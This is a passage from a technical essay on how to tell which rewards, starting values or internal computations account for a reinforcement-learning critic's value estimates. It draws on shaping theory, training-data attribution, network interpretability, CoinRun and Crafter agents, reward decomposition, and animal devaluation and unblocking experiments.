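The second learner's best value in the next state is higher by Φ(s′), and its old value is higher by Φ(s). Its error is

r + γ[max Q(s′,·) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s,a) + Φ(s)]

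The two expressions contain the same terms, so both learners make the same change, and by induction they do so throughout training.

Their behaviour also matches if their choices depend only on the differences between the action values in a state, since Φ(s) raises all the action values there by the same amount. Wiewiora calls such policies advantage-based. They include always taking the highest-valued action, taking it except for occasional random moves, and choosing each action with a probability that rises exponentially with its value. The result extends to other TD methods.

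In the corridor, let Φ be 0.5 at C and zero elsewhere. These are the records of the first step out of C, for state values:

| On leaving C in episode 1 | With shaping rewards | With starting values |
|---|---|---|
| Value before | 0 | 0.5 |
| Reward from the environment | 1 | 1 |
| Reward the learner receives | 0.5 | 1 |
| Target | 0.5 | 1 |
| TD error | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Change in value | 0.25 | 0.25 |
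| Value after | 0.25 | 0.75 |

A log of errors, changes, actions and environment rewards is identical for both learners. An investigator could distinguish them using a copy of the starting table, a log of the rewards after shaping, or a log of the full targets. The finished tables also differ, with 0.5 at C for the first learner and 1 for the second. But to tell from these values which learner received shaping, the investigator would have to know C's correct value under the task's own reward.

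After one episode, the second learner's table is 0, 0.225 and 0.75, the same values the learner with a zero start had after two episodes. Starting C at 0.5 had the same effect as one rewarded episode, and from then on the two learn identically. A log that begins after the first few episodes therefore cannot show whether its initial values came from rewards or from the engineer.

Müller and Kudenko (2025) describe limits to Wiewiora's equivalence in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. The potential must be zero at the end of an episode, even if the episode ends only because of a time limit. Adding a constant c to every reward is equivalent to shaping with a potential of c/(γ − 1), except on the last step. For example, with a discount of 0.9, a penalty of 0.01 per step has the same effect as raising the starting values by 0.1. But on the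 last step the shaping term would be −0.1 instead of −0.01, and this difference can change which policy is best. A potential that changes during training still preserves the optimal policy but no longer matches any choice of starting values.

Starting values also influence what the agent experiences. Müller and Kudenko trained an agent to cross a 25-by-25 grid, using the optimal values as the potential. It converged quickly when all action values started at 0, but had not converged after 100,000 steps when they started at −1 or 1. The exact split measures only a starting value's direct share, not its effect on which rewards the agent found.

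### More updates or a nearer reward

B's value of 0.45 after three episodes is also about what a fully trained critic would assign to a room seven or eight steps from the exit. Masset and colleagues designed their third task around this ambiguity. With a single discount factor, a high value for a cue may mean that the reward is near, or only that the estimate has had more positive updates since it started at zero.

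A count of visits to each state, or a second critic trained on the same steps, would help resolve this. If the second critic has a discount of 0.5, its value for B after three episodes is 0.25, compared with 0.45 for the first critic, which has a discount of 0.9. The ratio of the values equals the ratio of the discounts, as expected for a reward one step away, because unfinished learning has halved both values. This comparison requires the two critics to have the same starting values and step sizes, and training records would show whether they did.

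### Rewards built from the critic's own estimates

In ordinary shaping, the engineer chooses the potential in advance. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the critic's current value estimate V, multiplied by a factor η. The reward on each move becomes r + γηV(s′) − ηV(s), so the critic learns partly from its existing estimates.

For simple TD learning, collecting terms shows what this does. The TD error is

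r + (1 + η)[γV(s′) − V(s)] = (1 + η)[r/(1 + η) + γV(s′) − V(s)]

This is the error of an unshaped learner whose reward is r/(1 + η) and whose step size is 1 + η times as large. With η = 1, the corridor's values settle at 0.405, 0.45 and 0.5, half their usual size. Adamczyk and colleagues prove that their version for action values converges when η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), an upper limit of about 0.05 for a discount of 0.9. Of the factors from 0.5 to 10 that they tried on 40 Atari games, about 2 worked best overall, so the proof does not cover the settings they found useful. They also show that no fixed potential produces the same updates, so Wiewiora's equivalence does not apply to their method.

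A log of received rewards is misleading here. With η = 1 and a step size of 1/4, B's value after three episodes is 0.225. The log contains rewards of 0.225 for leaving B in the second and third episodes, although the environment never gave a reward there. Splitting B's value by received rewards would attribute 0.098 of it, or 44%, to B's own rewards. But those rewards were C's value in another form, and C's value came from the reward at the exit.

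The circularity can be resolved if the log records the task reward and the shaping term separately, along with η. The shaping term is a weighted sum of current values, so the update is still linear in the task rewards, and tracing the shares through it attributes all of B's value to the exit. This method does not work when the critic is a neural network.

### Deleting an update or rerunning the training

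For a table or a linear critic trained by TD, a reward's share of a value is exactly how much the value would fall if that reward had been zero and everything else in the log had stayed the same. Skipping the whole update that contained the reward can lower the value by a different amount. In the corridor, B's value falls by 0.225 if the second reward is zero, but only by 0.1125 if the critic skips that reward's update, because the update also halved what C retained from the first reward. Skipping B's own update in the third episode lowers its value by 0.225, although that step had no reward.

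Both comparisons keep the later experience fixed. In real training, a different reward would have led to different choices and so to different later rewards.

Suppose a newcomer to a town chooses between two cafés each morning. The coffee is worth 4 at the first and 10 at the second, but she does not know this. She keeps a value for each café, which starts at 0 and is updated with a step size of 1/2, and she goes to the café with the higher value. If the values are tied, she goes to the one she has visited less. On the first morning she happens to pick the first café, so its value rises to 2, and she returns there on the next two mornings. Its value is then 3.5, which is also the value of her morning. According to the log, 0.5 of that comes from the coffee she had on the first morning.

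If the first coffee had been worth nothing, both cafés would still have had a value of 0 after the first morning. She would then have gone to the second café, and its value would have been 7.5 after two visits. The effect of the first coffee on the value of her morning can therefore be given as an increase of 0.5, if the log is held fixed, or a decrease of 4, if training is rerun.

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) defines the two comparisons formally. Each update has a weight, which is 1 in normal training and 0 for an interaction that the learner observes but does not learn from. "Replay" changes one weight and trains the learner on the same later data. "Conditional intervention" keeps everything up to that interaction, changes its weight, and lets the altered learner collect new data. For small changes in the weight, the effect of intervention equals the average effect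 of replay plus a correction for how the change alters the probabilities of later data. The correction is zero when the learner has no influence on the later data.

Logs cannot supply this correction in general. Rege constructs environments in which every later sequence of data has the same probability and the altered learner would respond to each sequence in the same way. Intervening still has different effects in these environments because they react differently to a changed learner, and a record of the unchanged learner doesn't show those reactions.

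The correction can be identified if the learner influences later data only through its choice of actions and the investigator knows the action probabilities and the update rule. The investigator can then reweight each logged sequence by how much more or less likely the altered learner would have been to choose those actions. This requires that the original learner had some chance of taking any action the altered one might take. The newcomer's log does not meet this condition, because she was certain to return to the first café and has no record of the second. If she had occasionally chosen at random, her log could have included the second café's coffee.

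Rege also proves that the effects measured by replay and by intervention can have opposite signs in a two-round choice between two options. The paper attributes the reversal to a reward of zero that pushes the learner towards the better option, but under the update rule in its own example, a reward of zero leaves the policy unchanged. Reversals do still occur, as in the case of the newcomer. They disappear when learning is slow, because if the learning rate η is small and no action's probability is close to 0 or 1, the gap between the two effects is at most proportional to η², while the effects themselves are generally proportional to η.

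For neural networks, researchers estimate these effects from gradients. In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) study proximal policy optimization (PPO), which collects a batch of experience, makes several updates from it and then collects a new batch. They score a record by multiplying the gradient of its training loss by the gradient of the quantity of interest and summing the products over the updates that used the record. They confine the score to one batch because errors from ignoring the effect on later batches might compound exponentially. In the records that harmed learning most, the estimated advantage of the action, which depends on the critic, was wrong. In one small grid task, many of these estimates had the opposite sign to averages over simulated outcomes.

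A one-batch score can rate a record as harmful even when the record helps in the long run. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) give examples from a simulated lunar lander, where some steps that steadied the craft looked harmful within their batch but helped over later ones. Their method tracks the effect of removing a record through all later updates and, in its full version, through the later data too. They tested it by removing sets of records, retraining with fresh data, and comparing the real effects with the predicted ones. The rank correlation between the two (1 is perfect agreement) was 0.19 on one simulated robot and 0.22 on another, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for the older gradient score.

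The version that ignored changes in later data did as well as the full one. Liu and colleagues conclude that most of a record's influence passes through the updates, and they support this with a bound that assumes the learning rate shrinks from batch to batch. But the test covered only two consecutive batches, which leaves little time for a changed policy to gather different experience. Correlations near 0.2 are also too weak to show much about small differences between methods. Rerunning the training avoids the approximation, but a single rerun samples only one possible future, whereas Rege's definition averages over all of them. An investigator would therefore need many reruns for each reward in question.

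## What inspecting the critic's network can and cannot settle

Two networks can reach the same values in different ways. For the walk to the café, one network might estimate how many discounted visits the walker will make to each place and multiply each count by the reward for a visit. Another might store the numbers 6, 7.5 and 10 and look up the one for the walker's current place. The first network represents home's 6 as an expected outcome, 0.6 discounted visits to the café worth 10 each, while the second represents it as a property of home. If the coffee became worth 12, one number would have to change in the first network and three in the second.

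The proofs about state values considered only a critic's outputs, so they leave open whether we could distinguish these networks by their internal computations. If we could, an investigator with access to the network could see what a value consists of without a training log or a second critic.

### Features and weights

In their last step, many critics compute the value as V = ψ·w, where ψ is a list of features the network computes from the state and w is a list of weights that is the same for every state. Both café networks have this form.

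| Network | Features at home | Weights | Home's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected visits | 1, 1, 0.6 | 0, 0, 10 | 6 |
| Look-up | 1, 0, 0 | 6, 7.5, 10 | 6 |
| Expected visits, café count halved | 1, 1, 0.3 | 0, 0, 20 | 6 |

For any invertible matrix B,

V = ψ·w = (ψB)·(B⁻¹w)

because B and its inverse cancel. If B is I − γP, the inverse of the table of visits, it turns the features of the first network into a 1 for the current place and zeros elsewhere. The new weights B⁻¹w are then the visit counts times the rewards, which are the values themselves. So one change of coordinates turns "what the walker expects" into "what this place is worth". The last row shows a smaller change with the same effect on the reading. The walker there seems to expect half as many visits to a café that is twice as good.

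An investigator who inspects a network finds one particular set of features, but training only has to get the product right, and the columns are unlabeled. The network might hold the visit counts in any mixture, so the investigator has to choose the B that unmixes them. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) makes the same point about network explanations in general: changing the basis of a hidden variable, together with the function that reads it, gives a different explanation that is just as faithful.

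The network's nonlinear steps rule out some mixtures as actual networks of the same design. They do not settle how to read the network, since researchers often treat a feature as a direction across many neurons. A common tool for finding such directions is the sparse autoencoder, which learns a list of directions, only a few of them active at once. Using it to choose a B means assuming that meaningful features are rarely active. The expected visits to the café are above zero everywhere on this walk, so that assumption would favour the look-up.

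If measurement shows that the features are the true visit counts, and no feature is a weighted sum of the others across the states, the ambiguity disappears because only one list of weights gives the right values. *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026) builds a critic this way. Its features are the expected future totals of the value of shots, the loss of possession and the ball's presence in the attacking third, and separate weights give the worth of each. The paper also tries other weights on the finished features, but presents this only as a sensitivity analysis, because players with different rewards would play differently and the totals would change.

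Knowing how much each reward is worth is not enough to tell which rewards a value represents. If a coffee is worth 10 and a cake 5, a value of 6 could mean an expected 0.6 coffees, or 0.4 coffees and 0.4 cakes.

### Information in the network and information the value depends on

The first café network also contains the expected number of visits to the crossing. An investigator could read this number exactly from the second feature, but that feature's weight is 0, so it has no effect on the value. To find information in a real network, researchers usually train a probe, a small model that predicts some quantity from the network's internal activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information. To find out whether the output depends on it, researchers have to change the activations and see how the output responds.

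Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, used temporal-difference learning to train a probe that predicts from a language model's hidden state whether its answer will be correct. They found that the probe needed less than 1% of the hidden state's coordinates, which they called "value neurons". Setting these to zero, one layer at a time, lowered accuracy on a set of maths problems from 75.2% to 20.3%, averaged over four layers. Zeroing the same number of random coordinates left it at 74.6%. In one layer, zeroing the value neurons lowered accuracy by 16 to 40 percentage points on three reasoning tests but hardly changed it on two tests of factual recall.

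The model clearly needs these coordinates to reason, but it is less clear that this is because they carry an estimate of success. Xu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and mention that the chosen coordinates may overlap with those that have unusually large activations.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows how zeroing neurons can mislead. A small language model answered ten two-option questions about capital cities. Zeroing 12 selected neurons cut the correct answer's lead over the other option by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons made no difference. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with their activations on a different capital question had almost no effect. These activations were nearly the same for every question, so the neurons supplied a constant signal that the answer depended on, and they showed no sign of carrying information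 about the particular city.

Swapping activations between inputs is therefore a better test for a critic. The investigator runs the critic on two states that differ only in, for example, whether a coin is visible, and copies the suspected coin feature from one run into the other. If the critic's value estimate moves towards its estimate for the other state, the estimate depends on what the feature carries. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) uses another method, steering, to check whether a robot's control network uses a feature. Steering holds the feature at a large activation while the network runs. If that activation never occurs naturally, steering has some of the same weakness as zeroing.

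Even swapping can miss a feature if it is done in only one direction. Suppose a critic gives a high value when either the coin or the end wall is in view. When both are visible, removing the coin signal leaves the value high because the wall is enough, but restoring the coin signal in a run where neither is visible brings the high value back. If the critic instead requires both signals, removing either one lowers the value, and restoring only one to a run with neither does nothing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes this pattern for networks in general, so an investigator should test in both directions.

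### How many explanations fit one network

A full explanation of a critic would identify the parts that matter and describe the algorithm they carry out. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer networks, call those parts a circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's standards of evidence single out one explanation, using networks small enough to check every candidate explanation.

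One of their networks had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible sub-network on its own and found 85 that reproduced the behaviour perfectly. They then counted the ways of labelling each of these sub-networks' neurons as logic gates that agreed with the neurons' activations. They found an average of 535.8 labellings per sub-network, and about 45,500 in all.

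They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that responded to swapped activations exactly as an algorithm's variables would. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had just one. Choosing the sparsest circuit did not isolate a single explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates.

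These counts probably overstate the problem for someone with a specific question. Adding an idle connection to a circuit makes it count as a second circuit, and a critic's value could depend on the coin in every one of thousands of circuits. The two algorithms are more worrying, because they are incompatible accounts of what the network computes and both passed the test perfectly. The café's visit counts and look-up table are incompatible in the same way. A critic for a rich environment also has to be right about far more situations than a logic gate does. This may rule out many candidate explanations, but nobody can list all the explanations of a large network to check.

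Yavuz's other experiment addresses the question in three pre-trained language models, using two-step questions. The answer to one is Scar, the villain of *The Lion King*, and the model has to identify Simba on the way. Copying 12 neurons' activations from the simpler question about Simba made the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar". Such copying switched the preferred answer in 28 of the 32 cases across the three models. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of those 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common each caused the switch alone.

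Neurons shown to control an answer may not be its only source. Part of the effect was also disruption, since copying activations from an unrelated two-step question typically removed most of the correct answer's lead.

### Trained critics that researchers have examined

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to a coin at the end of the level. The coin is the only reward, so the critic's value is the discounted probability of finishing. *Understanding RL Vision* examined a network trained on this game for about 2 billion steps. One layer had recognisable features for coins, enemies and buzzsaws, and the study estimated how much each raised or lowered the value. When the coin feature responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, the value rose from 95% to 98% for one step.

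To check these readings, the researchers edited the weights to remove the buzzsaw feature's influence. The share of levels the agent failed because of buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, and other failures did not increase. When they made the buzzsaws invisible to the unedited network, that share was 32.2%, so the edited network must have had other ways of detecting them. This check measured the agent's actions and not the critic's value, although both came from the same network.

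Touching a buzzsaw carries no reward or penalty of its own in this game. It lowers the value because it ends the run before the agent reaches the coin. A strong link between a feature and the value therefore does not show that the feature's object was ever rewarded. The researchers could interpret the links only because they already knew the reward.

The link between the coin and the critic's value did not hold in a slightly different version of the game. In ordinary levels the coin is always at the end, so a critic can predict success from either. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) separated the two by comparing a critic's average value for 950 images with and without a visible coin. The value was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Every reward in training had come from a coin, but someone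 who examined this critic without knowing the game would reasonably conclude that its designers had rewarded reaching the wall at the end.

A similar caution applies to a critic in a richer game. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) studied an agent trained on Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional Minecraft. The agent receives 1 the first time it reaches each of 22 achievements, such as making a pickaxe, as well as 0.1 for gaining health and −0.1 for losing it. They swapped the inventories in the critic's input between early and late scenes and recorded the change in value. In 89.1% of the pairs they tested, both scenes had a lower value with the late inventory than with the early one. The game has no penalty for owning tools. The value falls because a full inventory is a sign that the agent has already collected most of the available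 rewards.

Naderi and colleagues also tested whether the critic's value reflects the rules of the game. A diamond can be collected only with an iron pickaxe, and in 95.61% of test states the value was highest when both were present. For iron, which requires a stone pickaxe, the figure was 87.67%. They conclude that the critic has learned a model of its world. Each episode has a new map, so the critic cannot simply have memorised places.

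But any accurate critic has to pass this test, however it works inside. In training, when a diamond and an iron pickaxe appeared together, reward soon followed, so TD would give that combination a high value even in a network that predicted no events. Editing the input shows what the value depends on, but not whether the critic computes an expected outcome or has a stored number for the combination.

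Researchers can also fit a simpler model to the critic. Kim, Jang and Han (2025), in *VRAIL*, approximate the value in the taxi task by a weighted sum of state features, or of features and their pairs, and find that carrying the passenger matters. The taxi earns its reward for delivering the passenger, so carrying the passenger matters because value is passed back from the delivery. VRAIL then uses the fitted values for potential-based reward shaping. After that, the learner also receives a bonus for picking the passenger up, so the source of the same weight would depend on when the critic was inspected.

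### A separate output for each kind of reward

A designer can avoid some of this inference by building the critic to keep the sources of reward separate. In a design that Juozapaitis and colleagues proposed in 2019, the designer splits the reward into named parts that add up to the total, and the network learns a separate value for each part. Earlier researchers had used the idea to speed up learning, according to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), which studied how well people understand explanations based on these separate values.

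If the coffee is worth 12 and costs 2, the outputs for the first walker are:

| Output | Home | Crossing | Café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 7.2 | 9 | 12 |
| Price | −1.2 | −1.5 | −2 |
| Total | 6 | 7.5 | 10 |

An ordinary critic stores only the last row. Separate action values can also explain a choice. Crossing is worth 2.4 more than waiting on coffee and 0.4 less on price, so it is better by 2 overall. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this comparison, known as RDX, and a more compact version, MSX.

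The outputs must all be based on the same next action. Suppose each were instead based on the action that maximizes it. For a walker at the kerb, the coffee output would be based on crossing, which gives 0.8 × 12 = 9.6, and the price output on waiting forever, which gives 0. They would sum to 9.6, but the most the walker can get is 8.

The names on the outputs are reliable only because the designer recorded each kind of reward separately during training. Suppose someone adds potential shaping, with a potential Φ, to the price rewards and subtracts the same terms from the coffee rewards. Total reward and total value stay the same, but the price output falls by Φ(s) and the coffee output rises by Φ(s). With Φ = 1 at the crossing, the coffee output there would be 10 and the price output −2.5. Anyone who tries to split a finished critic by kind of reward without those records therefore faces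 the same ambiguity between features and weights.

Each output has the same ambiguity as a single critic, because every proof about a single critic also applies to a single output. The coffee output's 7.2 at home could come from the café or from a kiosk on the way. Yau and colleagues suggest combining their belief maps with separate reward outputs, which would show both the place and the kind of reward. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) splits the value by time instead, with a prediction of the expected reward at each future step. None of these outputs shows which past experiences shaped it, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) suggests adding a separate method for that.

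A designer may also overlook a source of reward. If 3 of the coffee's 12 comes from the pleasure of talking to the owner, but the designer counts it as part of the coffee reward, the coffee output includes it and nothing in the network shows the mistake. If the designer leaves the conversation out of every part, the outputs no longer add up to the value of the full reward. An ordinary critic trained on the full reward alongside them would reveal the gap, but not its cause. Designers still have to use judgement to choose the parts. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023), which gives a robot one reward part for each relevant property of an object, says its method would benefit from a systematic way to split a task's reward.

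### A critic that copies another module's estimate

A value may originate outside the critic. Some agents have a separate planning module that predicts what a plan will lead to and may also predict how well the plan will succeed. If the prediction of success is accurate, TD learning can train the critic to simply copy it.

Suppose the critic's only feature is the planner's estimate u, with a single weight w, so that V = wu, and suppose u is exactly right. Then u − γPu = r, and the expected TD error in each state is

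r + γwPu − wu = (1 − w)r

For the walker, the error is zero at home and at the crossing, and 10(1 − w) in the café. Each visit to the café therefore moves w towards 1, where learning stops. The finished critic has a single weight of 1 and gives values of 6, 7.5 and 10. All the information about the coffee, the discount and the streets is in the planner. Swapping activations would show that the value depends on u, but the investigator would have to inspect the planner too to learn anything more.

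If the planner's criterion for success changed, u would change, and such a critic's values would also change immediately, without any training. TD errors would correct the critic only if the agent then visited the affected states and learned from the rewards there.

One objection is that a planner does not need to estimate success. It could predict only events, such as having coffee soon, with a stronger signal when the event is more likely or nearer, and the critic could learn how much each event is worth. The planner would then represent the expectations and the critic the worth of each event, much like the features and weights of the first café network. A critic is also unlikely to copy an arbitrary estimate, because a planner's score that had nothing to do with past rewards would not help predict them, so training would give it little weight. But the critic could still learn to copy a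 score that measures something else but tracked reward during training, as the end of the level did in CoinRun.

There is evidence that an estimate worth copying can exist outside the critic. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on the internal activations of a policy, a language model that was learning to solve maths problems. On new problems, the probe predicted the policy's average success over eight attempts better than a separate critic as large as the policy itself. They then used the probe in place of a critic during training. A linear probe does little computation, so the policy must do most of the computation behind the probe's estimates. The result doesn't show whether the policy already contains an estimate of success or only several signs of difficulty that the probe adds up.

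If an agent has a separate critic and planner, an investigator could copy the planner's estimate from one state into another, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the critic's value changes accordingly. A network like the CoinRun one has no clear boundary at which to make the copy, because the value and the policy share most of their layers.

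## Experiments that change the reward or the environment

In the corridor from A to B to C, a single reward of 1 at C and a discount of 0.9 give the rooms values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Separate rewards of 0.81, 0.9 and 1 in the three rooms, with a discount of 0, give the same values. Suppose an engineer removes the reward at C and trains the critic until its values settle again. If the discount is 0.9, A's value falls to 0 because C held the only reward. If the discount is 0, A's value stays at 0.81 because it comes from A's own reward. Explanations that fit the current values equally well can predict different values after a change, so an experiment can sometimes distinguish them.

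### Removing one reward

The four explanations of the corridor's values, told earlier, lead to four different outcomes when C's reward disappears.

| Discount | Route | Rewards at A, B, C before | Values at A, B, C after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | A, B, C | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.5 | A, B, C | 0.36, 0.4, 1 | 0.56, 0.4, 0 |
| 0 | A, B, C | 0.81, 0.9, 1 | 0.81, 0.9, 0 |
| 0.9 | A straight to C | −0.09, 0, 1 | −0.09, 0, 0 |

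When the engineer removes some reward from room C, each room's value falls by the amount removed multiplied by the discounted number of visits to C from that room. The engineer can therefore calculate these visits from the size of the reward change, without knowing the original rewards. One removal gives one column of the table of discounted visits. Changing the reward in each room in turn gives the whole table, and the engineer can then calculate the original rewards from the table and the original values.

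Removing a reward and letting the agent relearn shows how much of a state's value came from that reward only if the agent keeps behaving as before. Suppose room A also has a side exit with a reward of 0.5. The agent ignores the exit while the corridor is worth 0.81, but takes it once C's reward is removed. After relearning, A's value has fallen by only 0.31, to 0.5, even though all of the original 0.81 came from C.

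The result also depends on whether learning had finished. After three walks down the corridor, starting from zero, the critic gave B a value of 0.45. If the engineer removes the reward at that point, B's value still rises to 0.62 on the next walk, because it is catching up with C's value. To see the effect of the removal, the engineer has to train a copy of the critic with the reward left in place. Two walks after the removal, B's value is 0.73 in the copy and 0.51 in the critic without the reward.

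### Testing before the critic has relearned

A fully trained critic with a discount of 0.9 and a step size of 1/2 loses C's reward only gradually.

| Walks since the removal | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.675 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.709 | 0.45 | 0.125 |

A's value does not change during the first two walks, which is also what would happen if the discount were 0. An unchanged value in an early test is therefore no evidence that A had its own reward.

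An early test shows whether the agent stores its estimate or works it out from what it expects to happen, rather than which rewards produced the estimate. Suppose the man walking to the café drinks a bad cup of coffee at a friend's house and learns that coffee is now worth nothing to him, or reads that the road crossing has closed for good. His value for home, which was 6, now depends on whether he stored that number or works it out again.

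| How the walker gets home's value | Coffee now worth 0 | Crossing closed |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up a stored value | 6 | 6 |
| Multiplies stored visit counts by current rewards | 0 | 6 |
| Plans with a map of the streets | 0 | 0 |

The middle row describes the network from the last section that predicts 0.6 discounted visits to the café. New rewards change its values at once, but its visit counts are still based on the old streets after the streets change. Changing the reward distinguishes the first kind of walker from the other two, and only changing the environment distinguishes the second from the third.

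### Making a rat's food unattractive

Psychologists have run the first of these tests, called outcome devaluation, on animals for decades. They cannot read a rat's values directly, so they measure how hard it works for food. In the typical experiment that Daw and colleagues describe, a hungry rat learns to press a lever and then enter the food magazine, where a pellet arrives. The experimenters then make the pellets less attractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill of them or by pairing them with illness. Finally, they give the rat the lever again but deliver no food, so that it cannot learn during the test that pressing now leads to something unpleasant.

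*Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* (2025) shows the controls this requires. Rats worked for both food pellets and a sucrose solution. Over five two-day cycles, each rat received an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea, after one food and an injection of harmless saline after the other. The pellets were devalued for half the rats and the sucrose for the other half. Neither the injections themselves nor a general dislike of one food could therefore explain a drop in pressing for the devalued food.

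In the classic experiments, the results depended on the amount of training and on the task:

| Training | Action | After devaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Lever press | Rats press less |
| Extensive, one action for one food | Lever press | Rats press about as much as before |
| Extensive, two actions for two foods | Lever press or chain pull | Rats respond less |
| Extensive | Entering the magazine | Rats enter less |

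The evidence for the last row is weaker. In the experiment Daw and colleagues show, the effect was significant only when the researchers pooled the control rats with two groups that had brain lesions, and few other reports on heavily trained magazine entry had been published.

A rat that keeps pressing a lever after the food is devalued may have stored a high value for pressing that came from the food, or it may have come to find pressing rewarding in itself. These are the γ = 0.9 and γ = 0 readings of the corridor again. The test without food cannot tell them apart, but bringing the food back can. *Stimulus control of habits* (2023) gave rats sucrose pellets for pressing whichever lever matched a stimulus, then made the pellets unpleasant for one group with lithium chloride, while the other group received only salt water. In the test without pellets, both groups pressed the correct lever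 equally often. When presses brought pellets again, the lithium chloride group pressed clearly less than the salt water group. The value of pressing had therefore depended at least partly on the pellets, and it changed once the rats could learn from them again.

### Why training turns plans into habits

Daw and colleagues explain the pattern with two controllers in the same brain. One, which they link to the prefrontal cortex, searches a tree of possible consequences, such as a lever press leading to a pellet, and uses the pellet's current worth. The other, which they link to the dorsolateral striatum, stores a "cache" of action values learned by TD. The cache does not record which food a value was for, so a change in the food's worth cannot alter the value without new experience.

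In their model, each controller estimates how uncertain its own values are, and for each action the more certain controller supplies the value. Tree search uses experience efficiently, because one observation immediately affects the estimates for every state that leads there. TD passes the same information back one state at a time, so tree search is more certain early in training. But searching takes computation, and the model adds some noise for each step searched.

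The model also assumes that the task may change without warning, so old observations gradually become less relevant and neither controller's estimates become fully certain. After long training, the cache's estimates are more certain for the lever press, because the tree has to search two steps ahead and this adds noise. Magazine entry is only one step from the food, so the tree keeps its advantage there. With two actions and two foods, the same amount of experience is spread over more cases, which harms the cache more because it uses data less efficiently.

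Lesion studies are consistent with a division between stored and inferred values. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum's dopamine supply remain sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training, while rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, the basolateral amygdala or several other areas are insensitive to it even after moderate training. Jones, Esber and McDannald (2012), in *Orbitofrontal cortex supports behavior and learning using inferred but not cached values*, likewise found that the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, is critical when an animal has to infer a value but not when a stored one is enough.

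The model reproduces the qualitative pattern rather than exact response rates, as Daw and colleagues intended. Devaluation alone also does not show that the flexible controller searches a tree, since a controller using stored visit counts would pass the same test. The two controllers also may not stay separate. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011), Daw, Gershman and colleagues gave people a multi-step task in which planning and caching predict different choices. People's choices reflected both, and so did activity in the ventral striatum, which researchers had taken for a pure TD error. That activity mixed the two in about the proportions that best explained the choices.

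### Changing what a reward is but not what it is worth

Devaluation changes a reward's value but not its identity. Unblocking experiments can change the identity while keeping the value the same, which directly tests whether an animal learns only from a reward signal that is a single number.

These experiments build on an effect called blocking. If an animal has learned that an odour predicts two drops of milk, and a new odour is then added before the same two drops, it learns little about the new odour. TD explains this through the prediction error. Suppose the critic predicts reward by adding the weights of the odours present, which are 2 for the old odour and 0 for the new one. The prediction matches the reward of 2, so the error is zero and the new odour's weight stays at 0. If a third drop arrives, the error is 1 and the new odour gains some value. If instead the flavour of the two drops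 changes from chocolate to vanilla, and the animal likes both equally, the error is still zero. A critic trained on a single number should therefore learn nothing about an odour that signals only the new flavour.

McDannald, Esber and colleagues (2014), in *Orbitofrontal neurons acquire responses to 'valueless' Pavlovian cues during unblocking*, tried all three changes on six thirsty rats. They then presented the new odours alone, without milk. On the first three trials of this test, the rats spent more time in the milk well after the odour for extra milk or the odour for a new flavour than after the blocked odour. The time did not differ between the extra-milk and new-flavour odours.

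The argument depends on the rats valuing both flavours equally. In 13 two-minute tests straight after training, they showed no preference between chocolate and vanilla. Rats could tell the flavours apart, because when the researchers paired one flavour with nausea in a separate group of eight, every rat then drank less of it. The tests cannot exclude a small preference, and an unexpected change might itself be mildly rewarding. Either would give a one-number critic an error to learn from. Novelty is unlikely to have made the change rewarding, because the rats had long experience of both flavours.

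The team also recorded single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, 240 on the first day of training and 220 on the second. Of the 135 that raised their firing for at least one odour, 55 responded to all four odours, including the original one, and seemed to track how new or noticeable an odour was. Another 43 responded to the flavour odour, the extra-milk odour or both, but not to all four. As a group, these 43 fired about equally for a new flavour and for more milk. Someone who took their firing as a measure of value would conclude that the flavour odour had extra value that the drinking tests did not detect.

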